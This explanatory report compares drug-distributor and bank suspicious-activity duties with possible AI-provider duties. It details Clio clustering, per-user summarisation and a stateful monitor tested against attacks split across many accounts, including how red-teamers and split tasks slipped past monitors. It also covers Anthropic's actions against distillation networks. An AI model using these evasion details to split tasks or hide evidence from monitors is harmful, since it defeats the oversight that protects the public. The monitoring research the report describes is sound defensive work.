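The court deferred to DEA on both the facts and the meaning of the regulation, so the ruling is stronger evidence that DEA's reading was reasonable than that it was the best one. But most of the misconduct would have looked bad under any reading. For example, an employee doesn't need to make a difficult judgement about probability to see that it's wrong to edit an order so that it no longer triggers an alarm.

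Distributors have had more reason to complain about uncertainty. The law firm Frier Levitt points to a 2008 settlement that let the distributor McKesson ship potentially suspicious orders without reporting them if a detailed review found a legitimate purpose. DEA later penalised McKesson for failing to report orders of unusual size, pattern and frequency. DEA's *Suspicious Orders of Controlled Substances* (2020) proposed adding the choice between reporting and investigating to the agency's regulations, with seven days to complete an inquiry. Congress had already made the basic duty statutory in 2018. According to DEA, the statute covers a suspicious series of orders as well as a single one, and requires the monitoring system to comply with privacy laws.

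A flag in the worked example has an 8.7% chance of being right, which might well be enough to trigger a duty to investigate or report.

### Suspicious activity reports

Banks file suspicious activity reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. A bank must generally file one when transactions total at least $5,000 and it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime or that the customer is trying to evade reporting rules. The same threshold and standard apply when a transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for that customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the available facts.

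"Has reason to suspect" is an objective test, like constructive knowledge, but it requires less evidence. If a florist deposits $9,500 in cash every morning and a reasonable bank would have been suspicious, the bank can't defend itself by showing that its clerk sincerely noticed nothing odd.

Banks must also run an anti-money-laundering programme, which includes internal controls, staff training, independent testing and checks on who their customers are. Failing to monitor is therefore a violation in itself. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. According to the US Justice Department, the bank had left 92% of its transaction volume, worth $18.3 trillion, outside its automated monitoring between 2018 and April 2024. YouTube, by contrast, was free to limit its own monitoring under *Viacom v. YouTube*.

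A bank must report a suspicious pattern within 30 days of detecting the relevant facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, so it may have to report before it knows who is responsible. It must not tell the customer about the report, since a warning could help a criminal hide the money. Federal law protects the bank from lawsuits by the customer over the report, but appeals courts have disagreed about whether this protection requires good faith. The Eleventh Circuit required at least a good-faith suspicion in 1997, while the Second Circuit found no such condition in the statute in 1999.

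A bank can have enough evidence to report a customer but not enough to stop serving them. Filing a report does not require the bank to close the account, and investigators sometimes ask it to keep the account open so that they can trace the money.

### Over-reporting

Financial businesses filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, or roughly 12,600 a day. A bank risks heavy penalties for missing a criminal but risks little by filing an unnecessary report, and the legal protection for reporting reduces that risk further.

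The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of them about their work in 2017. The banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4% of reports. If that rate was typical, about one alert in 600 led to follow-up from law enforcement.

The banks were arguing for lighter rules, and follow-up is a poor measure of usefulness because an investigator can find a report in FinCEN's database and use it without contacting the bank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed staff at six law enforcement agencies and estimated that over 72% had used banks' reports, of large cash transactions as well as suspicious ones, in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Both findings could be true, because a database can be valuable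 to most investigators even if they never use most of its contents.

The economist Előd Takáts has shown in a theoretical model how excessive reporting can do damage. If fines for missing a crime are high enough, a bank reports everything that could conceivably turn out badly. The government then learns little from the bank's judgement, because it can't tell which customers the bank was really worried about.

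In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators issued guidance meant to reduce unnecessary work. It said that a transaction near the $10,000 cash-reporting threshold is not suspicious for that reason alone, and that banks do not have to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. Skipping that documentation saves time on plainly false alerts, but it makes bad decisions harder to find. DEA's case against Masters, for example, depended heavily on gaps in the paperwork.

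### Customer checks and incident reports for AI

In 2023 the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim suggested extending banks' duty to know their customers to companies that rent out enough computing power to train advanced models. A related rule, proposed by the US Commerce Department in January 2024, would have required cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report foreigners who used their servers to train large models that could assist malicious hacking. Companies would have had to identify these customers when they opened an account, even without any sign of misuse. The rule would not have covered people who only chat with a finished model. The proposal lost part of its legal basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked an executive order on AI.

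The main state laws require incident reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or theft of its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

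User misuse mostly falls under the first of these, and the threshold is very high. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A developer that discovered a ring of 200 accounts defrauding pensioners would not have to report it. The law also doesn't require developers to identify their customers or screen conversations. But large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so one that promised to monitor for misuse could face a penalty for failing to do so.

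New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 counted the 72 hours from when a developer had enough information for a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. The governor's office later described the period as starting when the developer determines that one has occurred. The reasonable-belief test is closer to the banks' standard, but both versions require reports only of grave incidents, so an account that merely looks odd would not qualify. Illinois has a comparable law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

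Several bills in Congress would add federal duties. *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes one that Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, summarised in *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), defines critical safety incidents much as California does. It would also require large developers to report catastrophic risks from their models, which could cover warning signs that appear before anyone is hurt. Trahan has since revised the bill, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revision with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a bipartisan discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None of the three was law in early December 2026.

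| Measure | Main duty | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce proposal (2024) | Identify foreign cloud customers | Opening an account |
| SB 53, California | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Discovering an incident |
| RAISE Act, New York | Report incidents within 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (Moran's bill) | Report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days | Discovering them |
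| FRONTIER Act, July version | Report critical safety incidents; large developers also report catastrophic risks | An incident, or a risk arising from the model |
| MONITOR Act | Obtain approval for an advanced model | Plans to release it |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Let government evaluators test models | Plans to deploy a model, even internally |

Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts as mainly about whether a model is safe enough to use or release. The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A fraudster's deliberate misuse is a different problem, because the model does what he intends and the evidence builds up in his account after the model's release.

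The reporting laws also depend on what a developer discovers, but unlike the drug regulation, they don't require a detection system. A developer that logged little and reviewed nothing would therefore have fewer incidents to report. "Incident" may also be hard to define. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, there was still no settled definition of the "critical" incidents that companies must report (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

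### Orders, payments and conversations

The best reason to extend suspicious-pattern duties to AI providers is that these duties would give companies a legal reason to look for misuse, which *Cox* and *Taamneh* do not. A monitoring duty like the banks' would make a provider responsible for how well it monitors and investigates, so no court would have to decide whether the company wanted a user's crime to succeed. An agency that received reports from several providers could also recognise a user who moved to a new provider after a ban, as the DEA can recognise a pharmacy that changes wholesalers.

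The analogy is weakest on what counts as unusual. The DEA's regulation works because an order is for a number of tablets of a named drug, and the buyer is a registered pharmacy whose records the distributor can demand. A payment also has an amount, a date and two account holders, but a conversation has no comparable unit. A user who asks forty questions about poisons may be planning a murder or researching a novel, and comparing her questions with those from her previous six months would also flag any novelist who had started a new book.

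Some AI use does resemble drug orders, in that a provider can count requests, new accounts per payment card and repeated attempts to get past a safeguard without reading much of what people write. A business customer that suddenly sends fifty times its usual traffic is no harder to notice than a pharmacy that doubles its oxycodone order. The provider would find it harder to question that customer, though, because it has no equivalent of the pharmacy's monthly dispensing list and often no registration to check. Requiring customers to identify themselves would help with this and with finding one person behind many accounts, but it would take away anonymity that dissidents and abused spouses may need, and criminals could evade it by buying stolen identities.

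Privacy is a more serious objection. A drug distributor that investigates an order learns how a pharmacy does business, but someone who investigates a flagged chat may read about the user's illness, marriage or religious doubts. If the provider reported the user in secret, as a bank does, the user could not explain, for example, that the chat was research for a book.

American law also protects communications more than bank records. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the records their banks keep, which makes compulsory reporting by banks easier to defend. In 2018 it declined to extend that reasoning to phone companies' records of customers' locations. It has not decided whether chats with an AI should be treated like bank records or like private letters. If the government ordered providers to search chats, a court might treat the provider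 as a government agent and apply the constitutional limits on searches. The existing law on child sexual abuse material largely avoids this problem because it requires online services to report such material once they know of it but expressly does not require them to search for it.

The banks' experience also suggests how large an AI reporting system could become. If the provider of a chatbot with 800 million weekly users reported one in every 10,000 users each week, it would send about 4.2 million reports a year, nearly as many as all US financial businesses sent in 2023. Most would probably concern innocent people, and an agency would need thousands of staff to read them properly.

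Lawmakers could adopt the duty to investigate without the duty to report every unresolved case. A provider might have to run a detection system for a short list of grave harms, investigate the system's flags and record its reasons for clearing each case. Inspectors would check a sample of those records. Staff could then settle most alerts without sending anyone's chats to the government. If an employee cleared a flag "with reservation", an inspector could still find the record, and the provider would have to explain why it kept serving the account. Proposals made after the Tumbler Ridge shooting address when to call the police, a decision that would need a separate, higher threshold.

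## Detecting patterns across accounts with Clio and stateful monitoring

A drug distributor can spot an unusual order by counting tablets, but an AI provider first needs a way to compare millions of conversations about unrelated things. Anthropic built a tool called Clio that groups conversations by subject, so that staff can look at the groups without reading the chats. Researchers have since developed a similar method that works fast enough to stop a request before the model acts on it. With either method, the provider must decide whether to keep the ability to trace a pattern back to particular accounts.

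### How Clio groups conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio* that users send millions of messages a day, far more than staff could review, and that many contain sensitive information. Clio takes a sample of conversations and has a model answer preset questions about each one, such as what task the user wanted done. For a long exchange about a broken spreadsheet, the model might describe the task as "fix an error in a budgeting formula". Clio also records simple facts like the number of turns.

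Clio then converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places descriptions with similar meanings close together. The k-means algorithm sorts these embeddings into *k* clusters. The analyst chooses *k*, which may be in the thousands. The algorithm assigns each embedding to the nearest of *k* central points, moves each point to the average of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until the clusters stop changing. A model reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and summary, and Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy from broad subjects to narrow ones.

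Because this method compares meanings, it can group requests that a search for identical wording would miss. It is also cheap, at an estimated $48.81 for 100,000 conversations.

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, the system removes private information in four stages. A model describes each conversation without private details, and Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. The model that summarizes the clusters has instructions to leave out private details, and another model deletes any cluster whose summary still reveals something private. Discarding small clusters protects individuals, but it also hides misuse by one person or a handful of accounts.

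### Accuracy and privacy tests

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages on known topics. Clio placed 94% of them in the correct one of 20 broad categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. It was less accurate on a similar set of chats about harmful or unethical subjects, which matter most for finding misuse, placing 84% correctly among 18 categories. The researchers attribute the drop partly to overlapping categories and partly to the model's evasiveness about such material, which also lowered the quality of the test chats.

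They also checked 5,904 cluster assignments by hand and found that, on average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

To test Clio's privacy protections, researchers ran 5,000 real conversations through the system. About 10% of the original chats contained information that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. That figure fell to about 1.5% after the first summaries and to zero in the cluster summaries. A model made these judgements. It had been right 98% of the time on a separate set of 1,237 examples.

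Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and opened it to some outsiders. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies by groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered roughly 250,000 conversations, and the researchers received only aggregate results. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that a team at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from those results and failed. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered private facts from up to 65% of the artificial medical chats they ran through their own copy of Clio, and they dispute that the Imperial audit rules out such leaks.

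### From a cluster back to an account

Anthropic uses a different version of Clio to look for misuse, one that keeps small clusters and skips the final privacy check. The results "can be linked back to individual accounts" (Anthropic, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*), and only a few authorised staff can see them.

Tamkin and colleagues give three examples of what the safety version found. In the first, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to abuse the service, and Anthropic removed them. In the second, many accounts used an identical, complicated prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic says it removed these accounts for coordinating, since it does not generally close an account over a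 single explicit chat. The third was a group of high-traffic accounts that turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

The keyword case is good evidence that a pattern can reveal misuse that no single chat would. But three chosen successes are weak evidence about Clio's error rate, because Tamkin and colleagues do not report how many suspicious clusters turned out to be harmless. Anthropic guards against such errors by having authorised reviewers examine suspicious clusters, and it does not automatically ban accounts based on a cluster.

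Clio can also improve the detectors that flag individual chats. Anthropic had a model rate how concerning each conversation in a sample was, then compared the average rating in each cluster with how often its classifiers had flagged those conversations. The classifiers were wrongly flagging requests for help with CVs and with the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* characters, and failing to flag translations of sexually explicit text. Anthropic could correct these faults without identifying any users.

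### Summaries of one user's activity

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by clicking and typing. A user who asks it to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and a single click is not enough to tell which.

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes the method Anthropic adopted. One model summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words). Another model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from the same user, and writes a report on what the user seems to be doing. It also rates the potential harm and cites particular interactions as evidence. If a reviewer agrees that the report suggests a violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Anthropic warns or bans the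 user only after this check.

Staff judged 96% of summaries of single interactions accurate enough to assess harm and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues found the reports on users harder to evaluate because these involve more inference. The researchers measured the precision and recall of the harm ratings but did not publish the figures. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions had not specifically mentioned.

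Clio looks for patterns across many users, while hierarchical summarisation usually combines many interactions from one account into an account-level signal. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), investigators used both methods, along with classifiers, in cases that ended in bans.

### How a stateful monitor works

Clio analyses conversations that have already happened, so it may find a hacking campaign after the damage is done. Standard monitors can block a request immediately, but they consider only the conversation it belongs to. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, designed a monitor that responds immediately and also remembers what other accounts have asked. It handles each new request as follows:

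1. A standard monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. The system computes an embedding of this text and compares it with the centre of every existing cluster.
3. If no cluster is similar enough, the system starts a new one. Otherwise it adds the request to the nearest cluster and adjusts that cluster's centre.
4. It stores the text and the score in the cluster's memory and discards duplicates.
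5. If the request is suspicious enough by itself, or the cluster has accumulated enough evidence from other sessions, a second model reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier entries. It then allows or refuses the request.

The system decides whether a cluster has accumulated enough evidence by adding up the cluster's *k* highest scores and checking whether the total exceeds a threshold. At least *k* entries must also have scored above a minimum. Suppose that *k* is 5, the threshold is 2.5, and the standard monitor refuses a request only if it scores above 0.9. Five requests in a cluster, each from a different account and each scoring 0.55, would all get past the standard monitor. Their scores total 2.75, so the second model would review the next request that joined the cluster.

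Brown and colleagues instruct the second model to give more weight to similar evidence from separate sessions than to repetition within one session, and to treat the scores as hints rather than proof. They also warn in the instructions that their policy can block legitimate security work.

The method is fast because it compares each request with a limited number of cluster centres rather than with every earlier conversation, and because it rarely calls the second model. About 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with a standard monitor.

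### Results with simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on 50 simulated attacks, in which AI agents attempted exercises from cybersecurity benchmarks while spreading the work over many accounts. They randomly mixed in 10 or 100 harmless conversations from public collections for each harmful one, so a stream with 272 harmful conversations could include 27,200 harmless ones. They repeated the test five times with new samples of harmless traffic, and used the same small OpenAI model to make judgements in both the stateful and the standard monitor.

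A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused something. The table gives the results with 100 harmless conversations per harmful one and converts the rates into counts.

| Monitor | Campaigns caught | False positive rate | Harmless conversations refused, out of 27,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
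| Standard | 55% | 1.47% | 400 |
| Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% | 400 |
| Standard | 85% | 9.01% | 2,451 |
| Stateful | 85% | 4.30% | 1,170 |

When both monitors mistakenly refused 400 conversations, the stateful monitor caught about 11 more campaigns in every 100. When both caught 85% of campaigns, it refused about 1,280 fewer harmless conversations. That is a substantial improvement, but most of the conversations it refused were still harmless. Even if it had refused all 272 harmful conversations at the 85% setting, the 1,170 harmless ones it refused would have outnumbered them by more than four to one. The imbalance would be worse on a real service if misuse were much rarer than 1%, as in the earlier worked example.

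Brown and colleagues also report that the stateful monitor caught attacks about 30% earlier. Part of this gain comes from missing fewer campaigns, because they counted each missed campaign as if it had been detected at its end.

With only 10 harmless conversations per harmful one, the stateful monitor caught 81.1% to 87.2% of campaigns at false positive rates between 2.35% and 3.09%. The standard monitor caught 75.0% at 2.72%. The stateful monitor did worse in the larger stream, where it had to refuse 4.30% of harmless conversations to catch 85% of campaigns. The false positive rates differ between the two tests, so these figures don't clearly support Brown and colleagues' claim that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows.

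Extra traffic is a problem because harmless requests also collect in the clusters. Suppose five moderately suspicious requests are enough to trigger a review, and harmless users contribute an average of 0.5 of these to each cluster. If the requests arrive independently, only about one cluster in 5,800 will reach five by chance. If harmless traffic grows tenfold and the clusters stay the same, the average rises to 5, and about 56% of clusters will reach five without any attack.

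The second model may clear many of these false alarms, but harmless entries can also crowd out the evidence it needs. The provider could wait for about 15 suspicious requests instead of five, which would make false alarms roughly as rare as before, but a small campaign might never produce that many. It could also use narrower clusters, but these might split a campaign among several clusters. A standard monitor avoids this problem because it judges each conversation separately.

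The simulated traffic makes it hard to predict how the monitor would perform on a real service. The harmless conversations came from coding agents and web chats. A real provider would also serve security staff who test their own networks, and classes of students who attempt the same hacking exercise at the same time. These users would produce clusters of similar, suspicious requests from many accounts, much as an attack would. Brown and colleagues also treated benchmark exercises as forbidden, though they do not recommend this as a real policy. All the attacks came from the same software, so they may have resembled one another more than attacks by unrelated criminals would.

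Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, argue that benchmark results probably overstate real safety because real attackers can be more inventive. They tested 17 monitor configurations on a different set of transcripts. The best were good at separating harmful transcripts from harmless ones. But when a user had split a harmful task into smaller requests, all of them were poor at raising an alert after the agent's first harmful step and before it completed the task.

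Brown and colleagues had six people attack successive versions of their monitor for two months, with full access to the scores and cluster assignments. The tests showed that related requests could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed review, and that ambiguous examples stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design in response. They also found that the monitor caught people who kept trying to break the model's safeguards, because they reused similar attempts across accounts. The researchers still conclude that a determined attacker can hide evidence and complete part of a task.

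### What a match proves about one account

A request in a suspicious cluster resembles the other requests there, but that is not evidence that the same person sent them. The accounts that sent them do not form a linked cluster unless something else connects them.

The finding that 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in their cluster may give readers too much confidence in the rest. In a cluster of 1,000 conversations, about 970 would fit the description, but some of those may not break any rule. The descriptions may also be unfair. Anthropic warns that they sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the instructions favour labels that clearly describe harm. For example, ordinary legal guidance may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice".

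Two runs of Clio on the same data will produce different clusters, so whether an account falls into a suspicious one can depend on chance. Clio is good at revealing kinds of misuse that nobody had thought to count, but Anthropic advises researchers to measure how common a harm is with fixed-category classifiers, not with Clio's clusters.

Suppose investigators establish that one operator controls 150 of the 200 accounts in a cluster. With no other information, each account has a 75% chance of being one of them. Suppose also that 80% of the operator's accounts share a payment card with another account in the cluster, but only 1% of the innocent accounts do. The chance rises to 99.6% for an account with a shared card and falls to 38% for an account without one. If the provider banned all 200 accounts, it would ignore this difference and shut out 50 innocent people.

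Brown and colleagues' monitor acts on weaker evidence than a ban would require, but the consequences are milder. A programmer might have a request refused partly because strangers sent similar ones that week. She cannot see their requests, so she cannot explain how hers differs. That is frustrating, but she can still use her account and perhaps do the work another way.

### Retention periods and zero data retention

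A provider can recognise a pattern only if it still has some record of the earlier requests. By default, OpenAI keeps API abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to prevent harm. Approved customers can have their prompts and responses excluded from these logs. Under zero data retention, the provider does not normally keep a customer's content after processing it. Tamkin and colleagues excluded some trusted organisations with such agreements even from Clio's safety runs, so misuse by an employee there would not have appeared in any cluster.

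A 30-day limit also hides slow campaigns. If a campaign produces one suspicious request a week, the provider will never have more than five of them on record at once. A longer period would help, but the provider would have to store more conversations from people who have done nothing wrong.

The conflict became commercially important in June 2026, when Anthropic introduced special data retention rules for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said its safeguards needed to store data for a period because some misuse is detectable only across many requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), business customers had to accept 30 days' retention to use these models. The rules applied even when customers bought access through other companies' cloud platforms.

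In August OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Axios reports the system looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal. OpenAI's staff would not see the prompts or responses, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026). OpenAI planned to begin introducing the system in September and to publish a technical paper. Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review and reporting.

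Anthropic dropped the data retention rule soon afterwards. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that businesses had objected to the rule because it made the models difficult to use with sensitive information. Anthropic promised a new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that would eventually offer the privacy protections of zero data retention.

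A provider that receives a signal without the underlying conversation might know that a customer's account had triggered an alarm but be unable to check whether the alarm was right. If the signal were no more precise than the detector in the worked example, eleven out of twelve alarms would be false. The provider could ask the customer to investigate, which makes sense if the customer is a hospital whose employee is misusing its account, but not if the customer is the criminal. It could also have software refuse further requests, but then nobody at the provider could review the mistakes.

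### Whether to keep the link to accounts

If Anthropic had been unable to trace activity to accounts, it could have learned that someone was using Claude to mass-produce search-engine keywords but could not have removed the people responsible. It could only have restricted keyword requests for everyone, including small businesses with a single website to promote. When misuse consists of ordinary requests in unusual numbers, tracing them to accounts lets a provider act against the misusers without restricting other users.

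The link can also protect people who are wrongly suspected. Because cluster labels are often exaggerated, a reviewer needs to read the conversations before deciding what an account was used for. If a user appeals a ban, the provider also needs to have kept enough evidence to reconsider it.

A system that can find every account in a cluster of spammers can do the same for people asking about abortion, asylum or union organising. Tamkin and colleagues recognise that such tools could threaten civil liberties. They say Anthropic restricts access and limits how long it keeps data, and that Clio does not support analysis by geography. These protections depend largely on Anthropic continuing to apply them. A court or government could also demand records the provider had collected for safety, much as news publishers obtained millions of ChatGPT conversations for their copyright case.

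Users may also avoid asking a chatbot sensitive questions, such as ones about an addiction or a violent partner, if they think someone could trace the questions to them or report them. This could happen even if no employee would ever have read the chat. The harm would be hard to measure because logs do not include conversations that people avoid.

Companies have a less admirable reason to prefer anonymous clusters, which is that they give plaintiffs less evidence. The *Concord* case showed that a plaintiff can use a company's own monitoring against it. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a company deleted names to protect its users or to stay wilfully blind.

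Anthropic answers some of the privacy objections by separating research from enforcement. Researchers do not need to know who wrote a conversation to study how people use Claude. If a research run reveals a prohibited activity, Anthropic passes the aggregate results to its safety team, which has its own tools for investigating accounts. This keeps users' identities from the researchers but does not limit what the safety team can look up.

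A provider could limit that too by storing account identities separately from the conversation summaries and requiring a recorded reason before anyone reconnected them. A reviewer might have to show signs of coordination or serious harm in a cluster before opening the relevant accounts, and could not open every account that had discussed the same subject. The provider would delete unused links between identities and summaries after a fixed period, perhaps 30 days. It would miss some slow campaigns, and a longer period might be reasonable for a short list of grave harms. For keyword spam, catching a few more slow operators would hardly justify keeping a traceable record of what everyone else had asked.

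## Anthropic's enforcement against linked account networks

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes what the company does after it traces a pattern to a set of accounts. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud, weapons software and risky biological research. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases, so they do not show how common any kind of misuse is. Anthropic is also the only source for most of the details, and in the largest cases it is accusing its competitors.

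### The campaign attributed to Alibaba

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. Developers often do it with their own models, because a small model that imitates a large one is cheaper to run. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports that Jacob Klein, who leads threat research at Anthropic, told Bloomberg that Anthropic improves its own models this way. Anthropic objects when another company secretly collects Claude's answers on an industrial scale to build a rival.

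Anthropic has an obvious commercial reason to object to distillation, but it also objects on safety grounds. A model distilled from Claude does not inherit Claude's safeguards, and in Anthropic's own research, distillation helped a model gain dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the collected answers contained little about those subjects.

Anthropic attributes the largest campaign it has measured to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that makes the Qwen models. It observed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The operators had two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which held nearly 5,000, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, two other Chinese developers. These accounts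 belonged to proxy networks, which resell or relay access to a model through many accounts and so hide who is using it.

*Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in June Anthropic had given US senators a much lower count of nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts between April and June. The later total is at least 122 million higher, even though its period starts a month later. At the peak rate, the additional 122 million exchanges would take about 41 days. Either the campaign grew greatly over the summer or Anthropic later attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

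A single request in such a campaign usually looks harmless. Someone who asks Claude to fix a program sends the same request whether they want a working program or training data. In Anthropic's figures for four companies, the number of requests per account is not always suspicious either. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, makes the GLM models, and Moonshot makes Kimi.

| Company and period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
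|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

These averages assume that every account was active throughout. A programmer whose software calls Claude automatically could easily send several hundred requests a day, and many people send six in a morning. A provider that looked at Moonshot's alleged accounts one at a time would have had little reason to close any of them.

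### Attributing accounts to an organisation

Anthropic uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to find accounts that belong to proxy networks. It then tries to identify the organisation behind them before it acts, instead of banning each account as it turns up. In the Alibaba case, closing nearly 5,000 accounts achieved little because the same operators had another pool ready. If Anthropic knows who the operators are, it can look for everything they control and close it together. It can also tell other providers and governments who they are.

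The disadvantage is that the accounts keep working while investigators collect evidence. At 3 million exchanges a day, a week's delay would give the operators 21 million more answers. That delay may be acceptable if it helps stop a campaign that has already run for months, but not if the accounts are helping someone attack a hospital.

Anthropic had explained some of its evidence in February 2026, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. ForkLog's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of ‘data theft’* quotes the company as saying it relied on matching internet addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and confirmation from industry partners. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* adds that metadata led the company to specific researchers at DeepSeek. Evidence confirmed by several independent sources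 is much stronger than a resemblance between prompts. But outsiders can't check it without the underlying records, which Anthropic has good reasons not to publish because they would help the operators of such accounts hide.

Even a correct attribution may not apply to every account in a network. Fortune (2026) reported that one proxy cluster ran tens of thousands of accounts at once, and Anthropic found several companies using the same services. A student in Shanghai who bought access from a reseller might share a network with Alibaba without distilling anything. Anthropic could still ban the student's account because it does not offer Claude in China, but it would be a mistake to record the ban as one for distillation.

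The person who wrote a request may not know that it was sent through a Claude account. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. One engineer, who was building an internal system for a large Chinese state-owned company, unknowingly sent code and working login credentials from several companies to Anthropic. He had not opened a Claude account or agreed to Anthropic's terms. An investigator who read his requests to find out who ran the network would also have seen the work of someone who was not involved in running it.

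Banning accounts cannot stop every distiller, because some buy Claude's answers instead of collecting them. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained on conversations bought from data vendors. Other apps and routing services had logged these conversations when people used Claude through them. Closing those people's accounts would have punished them for what the intermediaries did with their conversations.

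### Blocks, bans and identity checks

Anthropic blocks requests and bans the associated accounts when it is confident that the requests are part of a distillation campaign or other unauthorised use. It may demand proof of identity on weaker evidence, such as signs that someone is reselling Claude or connecting from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

An identity check lets a provider act on a signal that is too weak to justify an immediate ban. Suppose the provider in the worked example asked everyone it had flagged for identification, and 80% of the 9,500 misusers but only 5% of the 99,900 innocent users failed to supply it. The provider would then ban 7,600 misusers and 4,995 innocent users, raising precision from 8.7% to about 60%. But those innocent users would lose their accounts because they had no suitable document, missed the message or did not want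 to send a passport to an AI company.

Anthropic has also changed the product for all its customers. Claude now summarises its reasoning before responding, which makes collected transcripts less useful for training. This protects Anthropic against distillers it has never identified, but it also gives honest developers less information about why Claude made a mistake.

Misuse can come from the account of a company that is itself a victim. Anthropic describes criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money, who stole a key to an AI service from one of their targets and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The provider could have correctly traced the attacks to that key and still wrongly blamed the company that owned it. Cancelling the key and warning the company would stop the thief, whereas banning the company would also cut off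 all its employees and perhaps any product it had built on the model.

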